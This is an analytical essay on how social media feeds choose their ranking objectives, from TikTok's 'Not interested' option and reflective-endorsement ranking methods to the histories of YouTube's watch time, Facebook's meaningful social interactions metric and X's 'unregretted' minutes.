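In a newer study of TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) built automated accounts that simulated an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts to compare different reactions from the same starting point. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 percent for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75 percent for accounts that marked them "Not interested". TikTok puts this option in the share menu or behind a long press.

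After the accounts had shown disinterest for 200 videos, the researchers had some of them start watching the topic again. Among accounts that had only skipped videos, the topic clearly came back in 11 of 15 runs. Among those that had pressed "Not interested", it came back in five of 15, including one of the five sports betting runs.

For cooking, this could be what the user wants, since people change their minds. But for a gambler who is trying to quit, watching a few betting videos in a weak moment can undo her refusals of 200 videos. When her earlier statement conflicts with her latest behaviour, the system has to give more weight to one of them, and in those five runs it gave more weight to the behaviour.

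### The company writes the question

Users who answer a survey don't choose its questions. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions, each answered by at least 58,000 people in 18 countries, to see which best predicted whether someone would return the next day. Their model was right 78.0 percent of the time without a survey answer and 83.0 percent of the time with the answer to a question about returning to the platform. Accuracy stayed at 78.0 percent with "Was this video worth your time?" and was 78.2 percent, not a clear improvement, with a question about matching interests.

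Of the three questions, "worth your time" comes closest to asking whether the user is better off, but the answers did not help the company predict visits. A company that chooses its question by how well the answers predict retention will therefore prefer the one about returning. The woman who watches clips until 1 a.m. could truthfully answer that she is very likely to return and still wish she weren't. She is predicting her own behaviour, so a ranking built on her answer is closer to a better retention model than to a measure of what she approves of.

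Companies may also pick a question to support a decision they want to make anyway. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can test different wordings until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. In March 2026, YouTube began asking viewers how much a video felt like "AI slop", from "not at all" to "extremely", according to Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop in content quality push* (2026). Because the question contains an insult, it may well get harsher answers than a neutral question about quality.

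The company can also overrule the answers. YouTube wrote in 2021 that some people may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that it doesn't want to recommend them. This is defensible, since false information can harm people other than the viewer, but it replaces the user's judgement with the company's. More often, the company decides how much the answers count by setting their weight. Meta says its survey model gives videos with high predictions a "modest boost", without stating a number. In the example of the two videos, a weight of 0.25 would leave the clip with the promised surprise on top, even though the model predicts that most viewers like this one would say it wasn't worth their time.

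## Ranking by what users endorse on reflection

A woman who watches clips until 1 a.m. might rate every one of them worth her time and still wish at breakfast that she had stopped at 11, because a run of good clips can add up to a bad night. A survey under a video covers only that video, and it appears just as the next one is about to start. At breakfast she has some distance from the app and can consider the whole pattern, including that this was her third late night of the week. She can also judge what the app is for, which she can't do by rating a single clip. She might want to use it only for learning to cook.

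### Wants about wants

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), distinguished ordinary wants from wants about wants. He described two addicts who both crave a drug and take it. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and he wants that desire to be the one that moves him. The willing addict is content to act on his craving. Two people who watch clips past midnight can differ in the same way, even if their viewing records look identical.

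On this account, an impulse isn't bad in itself. If a viewer is happy to be someone who watches silly clips at midnight, a feed full of them gives her what she endorses.

But people can endorse a habit they are badly informed about. A viewer may be content with her habit because she thinks she watches three hours of clips a week when she watches fifteen. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) offers a standard that corrects for this. Railton imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. For Railton, what is good for a person depends on what her fully informed self would want her to want, given her actual position.

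That last condition matters for feeds because an informed adviser with perfect self-control could safely leave autoplay on for herself but would want it off for a viewer who has trouble stopping.

No platform can consult this adviser, and Sugden's doubts about an inner rational agent apply to her too. A platform can still get somewhat closer to her advice by asking people later, studying when they come back, or letting them state their values or aims before they scroll.

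### Asking the next day

To ask users about a visit hours or days later, a platform needs only a log of visits and a question to send. The question can include facts the user doesn't know, for example: "You spent 95 minutes here yesterday, 60 of them after 11 p.m. Are you glad you did?"

Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Reflect, not regret*, studied regret among 29 Android users for a week. They logged which parts of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and the messaging app KakaoTalk the participants used, asked about regret in short surveys, and interviewed them afterwards. Regret varied between features of the same app. Short recommended videos tempted people to watch a bit more, and the suggested posts beside Instagram's search box distracted them from what they had come to find. The study is small, but it suggests that a single figure for a whole app hides much of what people regret.

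Turning regret into a ranking is harder, because one answer covers a whole evening. If someone watched 10 cooking videos and 40 gossip clips, her answer doesn't show which ones she regrets, or whether she only minds the late hour. Regret is easier to use for choosing between two versions of a feed in an A/B test. Suppose a company shows fewer gossip clips to half of 10,000 users, and regret the next day is 26 percent in that group and 30 percent in the other. If everyone answers, the margin of error is about two points, so the company can trust the result. If only 2 percent answer, as with Kuaishou's questionnaires, each group has 100 answers and the margin is about 12 points. The company would then need 50 times as many users for the same precision.

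Minimizing regret also can't be the only objective, since an app that nobody opens causes no regret. Asking users again a week later would help to distinguish answers they gave when tired from their settled judgements.

### When people come back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, avoid asking at all. They extend the two-selves model from how long people stay to when they return. In their model, each visit makes another visit more likely for two reasons. The pull of moreish content is strong at first and fades quickly, while the pull of content with real value fades slowly. The rate at which a user visits at any moment is:

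visit rate = base rate + sum over past visits of (a × f × e^(−f × t) + b × s × e^(−s × t))

Here t is the time since a past visit, and the other letters have these meanings:

- a is the number of extra visits that the moreishness of that visit will directly trigger, on average.
- b is the number that its value will trigger.
- f and s are the speeds at which the two pulls fade, with f larger than s.

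Suppose an evening of gossip clips has a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, while a piano lesson has a = 0.1 and b = 0.4. Each directly triggers half an extra visit on average, so a company that only counted return visits would rate them equally. But the extra visits come at different times if we measure time in days and use the values from the paper's simulations, f = 4 and s = 1.

| Time since the visit | Extra visits per day after gossip | Extra visits per day after the lesson |
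|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

To use this method, a platform describes each item by a list of features and averages them over everything a user saw in a visit. It then finds the two sets of tastes that best explain her visit times, one for the fast pull and one for the slow pull. It ranks new items using only the tastes for the slow pull.

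Agarwal and colleagues prove that visit times are enough to separate the two pulls if the pulls fade at different speeds, the user has seen a wide enough variety of content, and what she sees does not depend on when she visited before. Real feeds break the last condition whenever they update after a visit.

The researchers tested the method on one simulated user and 1,000 items. Ranking by the slow pull gave this user the highest value the setup allowed. Ranking by both pulls together, their stand-in for engagement, gave almost half as much once the two sets of tastes conflicted even slightly. But the simulated user followed the model's assumptions exactly, and one test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, which would take a real person who opened an app 20 times a day 140 years to produce. The paper suggests treating similar users as one, which would reduce the time needed but blur the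 differences between them.

The model also assumes that users value whatever keeps drawing them back over time. But someone may return for a week to argue with a stranger, while a video that shows her how to fix a tap may give her no reason to return. Agarwal and colleagues leave out long-term addictive use, where people come back regardless of how their last visit went. The method can separate a brief craving from a lasting desire, but it can't show whether the user endorses either in Frankfurt's sense.

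### Ranking by declared values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users say which values they want to see more or less of. They use Schwartz's 19 values, as the audit of X did. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each post and scores how strongly it expresses each value, from 0 (not at all) to 6. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the system adds up the products:

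score = (weight 1 × strength of value 1) + … + (weight 19 × strength of value 19)

Suppose a user sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and power to −1, and leaves the rest at zero. The strengths below are invented.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague wins a prize and credits her team | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A nurse thanks the neighbours who fed her cat | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
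| A manager gloats about crushing a rival | 0 | 5 | 6 | −3.5 |

If the user lowers the weight on achievement to 0.25, the prize post's score falls to 4.5 and the nurse's post ranks first. Posts with equal scores keep the order that X gave them.

In one experiment, 141 American users of X filled in a 57-question survey about their values. The researchers then ranked posts from each person's own feed by one of that person's top values, and showed the first 20 beside the first 20 in X's order. When asked which feed contained more of that value, participants chose correctly 76 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. If they guessed at random whenever they couldn't tell, they recognized the right feed about half the time (0.52 + 0.48 ÷ 2 = 0.76). They chose correctly 90 percent of the time when the value was caring, but did no better than chance when it was avoiding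 upsetting others.

In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Some could adjust only one value, others up to five, and others all 19. People who changed one slider recognised their feed 73 percent of the time, and those who changed more than one did so 62 percent of the time. After the same correction for guessing, those rates drop to about 45 and 23 percent. Some people with a limit complained that they couldn't adjust everything that mattered to them, and some with all 19 sliders felt overwhelmed.

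Among the 47 people who could use every slider, the order of posts in the new feeds had almost no relation to X's. Two posts kept the order X gave them only about 53 percent of the time.

These experiments show that the system carries out instructions well enough for people to notice. But people were asked which feed matched the values, not which one they would rather read, so the results don't establish whether they liked it. Each person also used the system in only one session.

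### Describing a feed in words

The nineteen sliders can't express every preference. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out, for example, that a user can't ask for certain values in political posts only. Users can make such requests in ordinary language, and they can say what they want to use the feed for as well as what they like.

El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Bonsai*, describe a system that builds feeds this way on the social network Bluesky. It has four steps:

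1. *Planning.* The user describes the feed she wants. Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?* gives the example of someone who wants funny posts about dogs and news of the football club Arsenal, but nothing distressing or political.
2. *Sourcing.* A language model suggests accounts, hashtags and existing feeds to draw on, and the user edits the list.
3. *Curating.* The user writes rules for what should and shouldn't appear.
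4. *Ranking.* She puts her subjects in order and chooses whether recent, popular or relevant posts should come first, while the system explains the trade-offs.

Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for an average of 12 days. They found new content and filtered out posts they considered toxic or irrelevant. The researchers told Princeton University that users felt liberated, but that being deliberate about a feed took considerable effort. With 15 volunteers, researchers can find out whether the steps make sense to people, but not how many would keep a feed up to date after the novelty wore off.

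Part of the benefit comes from the effort itself, which makes people think about what they want before they start scrolling. A quicker version may lose that benefit. Since October 2026, Facebook has invited users to direct its Feed and Reels with written prompts, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026). A prompt typed in annoyance at the last post is a stated preference, but it is not much more reflective than pressing "not interested".

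MySky, another feed for Bluesky, has far more users than Bonsai and requires less of them. Jonathan Stray, who led the six-month trial of five rankers, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University present it in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026). MySky's settings show each stage of the ranking. Users set how much the feed draws on accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, subjects they have engaged with before and posts popular across the network. They also set the weight given to predictions of how likely they are to engage with a post and how constructive it is.

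By default, engagement and constructiveness count equally. Suppose a sarcastic post scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, and a patient explanation scores 0.5 and 0.7. The explanation ranks first, with a weighted score of 0.6 to the sarcastic post's 0.5. If a user raised the weight on engagement to 80 percent, the sarcastic post would rank first, with 0.68 to the explanation's 0.54.

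MySky had more than 60,000 daily users by late August 2026, according to *GreenEarth is now MySky* (Stray, 2026). This shows that a feed can attract people without ranking by engagement alone. But daily use is itself a measure of behaviour, and it doesn't show how many of those people have moved a slider or approve of their settings. Users also can't yet describe the feed they want, a feature that AT Protocol's *MySky* listed as "coming soon" on 24 September.

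### Ideals and idleness

People who describe their ideal feed may be describing what they wish they wanted to read. A man might sincerely ask for long reports on foreign policy, then find after a day's work that he can't face them. In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson asked why a desire about one's own desires should have more authority than any other desire. The man's wish to be well informed might just be a respectable desire that a stronger one overrides every evening.

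A defender of reflection can reply that the man judged too early. He needs to endorse life with that feed, which he can only judge after trying it. If he still wants the reports after a month of skipping them, he has a reason to keep them. Otherwise, he can edit his request. In the experiment on ideal preferences, people enjoyed the recommendations less but felt better off, which gives this reply some support.

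The slider results suggest another reply, which is to ask users what they want in their feeds rather than what they value in general. For the 47 people who could adjust every slider, the correlation between their settings and the values in their questionnaires averaged only 0.39. A person can care a great deal about tradition and not want to read about it on her phone, so a platform that took its weights straight from such a questionnaire would misjudge what many people want to see.

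People may also undervalue rest when they reflect on how they spent their time. Participants in Cho and colleagues' study judged their phone use partly by what they could have been doing instead, such as working. By that standard, half an hour of silly videos looks like a waste even to someone who needed the rest. A feed that minimised regret might therefore replace harmless fun with things that people feel they ought to watch.

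On Frankfurt's account, a person can endorse being idle. Schwartz's list of values also includes pleasure, which users can adjust with its own slider. When people re-ranked their feeds, posts about the welfare of others gained more than posts about personal success. That doesn't mean they wanted less fun, because pleasure and novelty were already the most strongly expressed values in X's own ranking, so users had little need to ask for more.

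A company that asks users whether they regret watching clips could ask people who spent the evening watching television the same question. If 25 percent of the television viewers and 30 percent of the clip viewers say yes, most of the clip viewers' regret probably reflects a general unease about leisure, and only the five-point difference is evidence against the clips.

### Echoes and the model's own judgement

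A feed ranked by someone's values might do little more than repeat them, as Epstein warned in the Stanford HAI article. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest two remedies. A platform could limit how far anyone can move a value from what most users see, so that nobody could silence an opposing value completely. It could also add posts that express other values but have broad appeal.

Both remedies overrule the user, who may have thought carefully about what she wants to avoid. A woman who has left a strict religious community might have good reasons to set tradition to −1. A limit has to be justified by what feeds do to public life, as with the rankers that reduced polarization, rather than by what she endorses. Ranking by values may also narrow a feed less than ranking by political labels, because people on both political sides post about caring or security. Nobody has yet measured whether value-ranked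 feeds narrow what people see over time.

The language model's scoring of posts is also choice architecture, because when a user asks for more caring, GPT-4o's scores determine which posts count as caring. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings of 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. On a scale from 0 to 6, the model differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while an individual rater differed from the other raters by 1.07. So the model rates values about as well as one more person would. An error of that size still matters when scores are close. In the example, one more point for caring would have tied the nurse's post with the post about the prize, although the gloating manager's post would have stayed last.

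Agreement with the average also hides disagreement between groups. A joke about a politician may seem cruel to one reader and brave to another. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that language models tend to reflect Western values, and they propose separate classifiers for groups that read posts differently.

"Constructive" is even more obviously a judgement, because MySky's designers chose both the idea and how to measure it. They look for reasoned argument, personal experience, curiosity, respect and attempts to communicate across differences. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that anger and strong disagreement can qualify. *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* (Stray, 2026) says that the project aims at both individual and public good, which are not always the same.

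Stray and DiResta answer that "there is no value-free algorithm in the first place". Thaler and Sunstein make the same point about a cafeteria, which has to arrange its food in some order, but the point doesn't justify any particular default in either case. Stray and DiResta's better answer is that users can inspect the ranking, see why each post appeared and reduce the weight given to constructiveness if they disagree with the designers. But the designers' judgement still determines the ranking for users who never open the settings, and Stray and DiResta themselves stress how powerful defaults are.

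### Effects on wellbeing over months

Nobody appears to have measured how any of these methods affects wellbeing over months. The studies of regret, declared values and Bonsai lasted between one session and a few weeks, and the model of return visits has never been used to rank a real person's feed. The closest evidence is the six-month trial that Stray led, where two of the rankers promoted qualities much like those MySky calls constructive. Wellbeing didn't change, but participants hadn't chosen those rankers or endorsed their aims, so the trial is weak evidence about feeds that people set up for themselves.

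A proper test would need about 35,000 people, split into two equal groups, to answer the final survey. A simple comparison of the groups would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.03 SD, half the benefit of giving up Facebook. MySky has enough daily users to make such a trial conceivable. It could help a random half of participants work out what they want from their feed and set the controls to match, leave the others with the default, and ask both groups six months later how their lives are going.

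## Who set the objective at YouTube, Facebook and X, and why

MySky's users can change the goal of their feed, but on the largest platforms executives and engineers choose it, and they have replaced it several times. For most of these changes, the only explanation on record is the company's own. Facebook is the exception, because Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, disclosed a large collection of internal documents in 2021. Motives that a company kept private are therefore more likely to have become public at Facebook than at YouTube or X.

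### YouTube: from views to watch time

YouTube's recommendations originally favoured videos that attracted clicks. In its 2021 post, YouTube gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. She clicks on one video after another and finds only fans talking about the match, but each click makes those videos look successful. Uploaders learned to exploit this by choosing thumbnails that would attract clicks. YouTube's 2012 post *Why We Focus on Watch Time* mentions "cleavage thumbnails" as an example.

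In March 2012 YouTube began choosing suggested videos by watch time, and it later announced the same change for search. The new objective counted watch time across the whole visit, including whatever the viewer watched next. A three-minute video that led to half an hour of further viewing could therefore rank above a ten-minute video after which viewers left.

In its 2012 post, YouTube gave growth as the first reason. People watched over 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household watched several hours of television a day, so the company had "a lot of growing to do". YouTube added that longer viewing was a sign of happier viewers and gave its partners more opportunities to earn money. When it explained the same change in 2021, it said it had wanted to deliver more value to viewers and did not mention growth or revenue.

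Views immediately fell by 20 percent. YouTube said in 2012 that total viewing time rose at once, but Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that it also fell, while the average time per video rose from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes. With 20 percent fewer views, the average would have had to reach about 4.24 minutes to keep the total steady, so a temporary fall is plausible. YouTube later said that watch time had risen 50 percent a year since the change, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, though some of that growth would surely have happened anyway.

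YouTube's next problem was that people could watch for hours and regret it. The 2021 post gives the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. Arab News reported that YouTube had started using a large, ongoing survey to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently. Two YouTube engineers, Jim McFadden and Cristos Goodrow, said the aim was to prevent the bad feeling that follows hours of uninspired viewing.

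YouTube and Mozilla disagree about how much the surveys count. Goodrow told Tubefilter (2021) that satisfaction was the most important thing for the system after "responsibility", the company's word for limiting harmful content. Mozilla argued that the evidence, including a 2019 paper by Google engineers, suggested that engagement still came first. YouTube hasn't published how much weight it gives each signal, so outsiders can't settle the question.

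### Facebook: "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would prioritize posts from friends, family and groups. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, changed the goal he gave product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for wellbeing than interacting with people. He also presented the change as a sacrifice, writing that he expected time on Facebook and "some measures of engagement" to go down.

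Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another motive in the internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people had been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible, and an employee gave both in an internal training video, saying that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Facebook told the public that it expected to lose engagement but didn't mention the engagement it hoped to recover.

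To pursue the new goal, staff created a metric called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note on how they built it in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The answers suggested that who was interacting mattered more than how they interacted. Staff also analysed experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments, and estimated how much each kind of feedback encouraged people to post again. MSI therefore reflected both what people said they valued and what kept them posting.

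| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five words or similar units. (Hagey and Horwitz give different figures for event replies but agree on the rest.) It then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

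Suppose a wedding photo gets 60 likes and one long comment, all from friends, so no discount applies. It scores 60 + 30 = 90. A post about immigration gets 5 likes, 10 angry reactions and 12 long comments, all from strangers, who use the comments to insult each other. It scores (5 + 50 + 360) × 0.3 = 124.5. The immigration post scores higher despite the 70 percent discount because a long comment earns the same points whether it insults or congratulates someone.

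Accounts of the results conflict. According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests in August 2018 showed that time on Facebook had fallen as predicted, while the drop in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Metz, citing a 2019 research note, reports that time spent looking at the News Feed rose during 2018, as did revenue. The two accounts may rely on different measures, but if the later note is right, Facebook gave up less than Zuckerberg had suggested. In Facebook's own surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

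Facebook also moved away from MSI when it reduced use. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and by the end of September they were adding more video to feeds in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions". This suggests that the team, at least, saw meaningful interaction partly as a way to get people to open the app.

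### The warnings and the later cuts

In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive articles were spreading furthest. One about things that white people are "guilty of saying" had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, but a Facebook researcher checked the pattern that November and found that articles with more negative comments got more clicks, both for BuzzFeed and for 13 other popular publishers and sites.

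Political parties complained too. Facebook researchers wrote in an internal report from April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated that 80 percent of its posts were negative, up from half, and blamed the new ranking. Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own conduct, so this is weak evidence of the size of the effect, but it is better evidence that people who post for a living had noticed what the ranking rewarded.

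Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this boost for political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. After presenting the proposal to Zuckerberg, she wrote that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

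*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook used all the reaction emojis, including "angry", to decide what to show people. It gave each reaction five times the value of a like because a reaction suggested that the post had made a stronger emotional impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021). An employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news (Machine Learning Times, *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*).

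Facebook cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points and then, in autumn 2020, to zero. Metz quotes a July 2020 planning document in which staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 was "more externally defendable". According to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a summary of the report by Merrill and Oremus, the change to zero had no effect on engagement.

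In a 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", a Facebook employee still answered "Probably", according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The employee wrote that people preferred ranked feeds and that usage dropped immediately whenever Facebook turned ranking off. But ranking also let people add distant acquaintances as friends without having to see their dull posts. The employee argued that this had made friendship on Facebook mean less and led people to share fewer personal things. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

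### Twitter and X: from missed tweets to "unregretted" minutes

Twitter showed tweets newest first until February 2016, when it introduced a feature that put the tweets a user was most likely to care about at the top. Twitter explained that people who followed hundreds or thousands of accounts were missing important tweets. The feature was opt-in at first, and Twitter planned to switch it on for everyone a few weeks later, with an option to turn it off. In the same announcement, Twitter said that people who used the feature tweeted and retweeted more, and told brands that their unpaid tweets had received more engagement in tests.

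A Twitter executive told SiliconANGLE (2016) that an earlier feature for catching up on missed tweets had improved engagement rates and laid the foundation for the new timeline. The Christian Science Monitor's *To keep the network growing, Twitter revamps people's timelines* described the change as an attempt to gain users, attract advertisers and improve the company's finances. Twitter's stated reason, helping people see tweets they would otherwise miss, was probably sincere, since people who follow a thousand accounts do miss things. But missed tweets were also bad for business, so we can't tell from the announcement which reason mattered more.

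After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he began stating its objective himself. That December, he said that people regretted the hours they spent on TikTok and that Twitter should optimise for "unregretted true human user minutes". In spring 2023, according to Gizmodo, he told advertisers that the goal was total "unregretted" user minutes. In October 2023, he explained that links got less attention because the algorithm tried to optimise time spent on X, as Axios' *Musk says X discourages links in posts* (2023) reports. In January 2025, in a post quoted by Social Media Today, he returned to "unregretted user-seconds" and complained that negativity increased user time but not unregretted time.

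Maximising unregretted time doesn't require reducing regret, even though the measure sounds like reflective endorsement. Suppose people spend 30 minutes a day on one version of a feed and regret 20 percent of that time, but spend 40 minutes on another and regret 35 percent. A company maximising unregretted time would choose the second version because it has more unregretted minutes (26 against 24), although regretted minutes rise from 6 to 14. YouTube's "valued watchtime" has the same weakness if the company simply maximises it, because a one-star video counts as zero rather than as a loss.

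X would also have to measure regret. Its closest published weights are the penalties for negative feedback, but someone who regrets spending a whole evening on X may not have given any negative feedback.

Musk has also reportedly used the ranking to promote his own tweets. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reported in February 2023 that engineers had exempted his tweets from the usual filters and multiplied their score by 1,000, which Musk denied. If the report is right, Musk's wish to be seen overrode both the users' wishes and the company's own formula. MEXC's *Elon Musk Says X Algorithm Prioritizes User Interests Without Political Bias* (2026) reports that he said in May 2026 that X aims to show people what they will find interesting, with no "thumb on the scale" beyond legal restrictions.

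Some of a feed's effects are accidental. In July 2026, X began boosting posts between people who follow each other. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes X's head of product, Nikita Bier, as saying the team had noticed that information about mutual follows was "missing from the algo". Without it, people saw fewer replies from friends and the reply section felt "like a battleground", which nobody seems to have intended.

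In October 2026 Musk announced models that better predict how long people will view a post and whether they will read it to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presented this as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) notes that X hasn't explained how much the new predictions will count. Finishing a long post takes more deliberate effort than staring at a short one, so the two predictions could favor different posts.

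### When companies accept less engagement

YouTube has deliberately reduced viewing of some videos. In 2019 it began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, such as those claiming that the moon landing was faked. Americans then spent 70 percent less time watching such videos when they were recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. However, YouTube said that these videos were no more engaging than others on average and that many advertisers avoided them, so it may have lost little by demoting them.

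Companies accept short-term losses for a better product, but no case here clearly shows one accepting a large and permanent loss for its users' sake. YouTube accepted 20 percent fewer views in 2012, but it expected more minutes of viewing in return. Facebook may have given up some of the time people spent on it in 2018, but it was trying to recover comments and posts. The quality measures that companies described at the 2024 workshop reduced engagement for a few weeks and increased it later.

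A company with a different source of income may have less need to maximize engagement. Netflix's income comes mainly from subscriptions, so it has a strong reason to care whether people think the service is worth paying for. Johnson notes in Behavioral Scientist that its share price fell 10 percent in a day in 2019 after it announced the loss of 130,000 customers, about 0.2 percent of the total. Yet until early 2020, Netflix played trailers with sound on its opening page and offered no way to turn them off, despite many complaints.

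Online shops profit from what they rank first, so they have an incentive to steer customers. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (2024) examines a large retailer that randomly showed some customers a personalised ranking and others a single bestseller list. The first group searched more and bought more. The researchers used a model of customer search to infer from the rankings what the retailer was trying to maximise. They found that it gave some weight to profitability, but the personalised ranking still substantially increased consumer surplus, the value customers get from their purchases beyond what they pay.

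An invented example shows how both can be true. Lamp A would give a shopper a surplus of 20 and the shop a profit of 5, while lamp B would give her 18 and the shop 8. If the shop ranks lamps by her surplus plus its own profit, it puts B first, by 26 to 25, and she gets 2 less than if it had ranked them by her surplus alone. But if the bestseller list would have led her to a lamp with a surplus of only 10, she is still 8 better off than without personalisation.

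The result shows that an architect with a selfish motive can leave people better off than a crude alternative would. It covers one retailer, and the size of the benefit depends on the researchers' model. Like the finding on Expedia's hotels, it may not apply to short videos.

### Reading the history as an alignment problem

In AI research, the alignment problem is how to make a system's behaviour match the values of the people it acts for. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) apply this problem to recommenders in *What are you optimizing for?* They argue that a feed should serve the goals of users, designers and society, but that its builders can train it only on what they can measure.

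They find that companies repair their recommenders in three steps. Staff first notice a bad outcome and name it, as with clickbait. They then find a way to measure it, usually by training a model on examples that people have labelled. Finally, they adjust the system to produce more or less of it. They can change what the system learns from, approve only updates that improve the new measure, or move individual items up or down the ranking.

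YouTube noticed that optimizing for clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails, so it switched to watch time. It then noticed that people regretted some of that time and added surveys. Stray and colleagues warn that moving from clicks to time may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They object that companies react to one problem at a time, often after it has become widespread, and that staff fix the problems they and their friends can see. The designers' own moral views therefore count for more than other people's.

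A proxy can also become less reliable as the system gets better at maximizing it. Suppose users find 60 percent of posts with many comments worthwhile, and 50 percent of other posts. A crude ranking that favours posts with many comments will improve the feed. But if the day's ten most-commented posts are mostly quarrels and only three are worthwhile, a more precise ranking that puts those ten first will make the feed worse. Publishers and political parties who learn what the ranking rewards then post more material that starts quarrels.

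Stray and colleagues cited Facebook's 2018 change as an attempt to serve wellbeing and noted that nobody had published its outcomes. Two months later, Hagey and Horwitz published some of those outcomes. The results fit the alignment reading well, since Facebook chose comments as a sign of meaningful contact and got more anger.

Stray and colleagues want the people affected to help set the goal, rather than relying on designers to spot each problem. They describe a volunteer food delivery service where drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences. Each model's output then counted as a vote on how to match deliveries. The organisers reported a fairer distribution, and participants thought the process was fairer too. A feed with billions of users and competing political factions would be much harder to run this way.

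### Do business incentives explain everything?

A competing explanation is that the systems work as intended and the companies' aims are the problem. Cooper and Arnao argue that social media companies can't raise the price of a free service, so they earn more by selling more attention to advertisers. Users find it hard to leave because their friends are there, and new competitors struggle to attract enough people. Companies therefore have little fear of losing users and don't have to offer the feeds that users would prefer.

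Zuckerberg's decision in 2020 is strong evidence for this view. His staff had already told him what the ranking was promoting and had a remedy that worked in early tests, but he would not adopt it widely if it materially reduced MSI. A better measure of harm would not have changed that decision, because he already had the relevant information. Facebook also retreated from MSI when it stopped increasing use, which further supports this view.

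But incentives alone don't explain why the measures companies used so often promoted things that helped neither the companies nor their users. If setting the angry reaction's weight to zero really had no effect on engagement, Facebook had been spreading low-quality posts for years without gaining anything. Facebook also lost users in India because of MSI, and Bier's missing data made X unpleasant for no apparent purpose.

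Both explanations are needed, and they call for different remedies. Better measurement can help when a company doesn't know that its ranking is failing, or doesn't know why. When a company knows and continues because the alternative costs too much, its incentives have to change, whether through competition, regulation or users who can go elsewhere. The alignment reading can obscure this difference if it doesn't specify whose values the system should match, because a feed that maximised advertising revenue perfectly would be aligned with the company.

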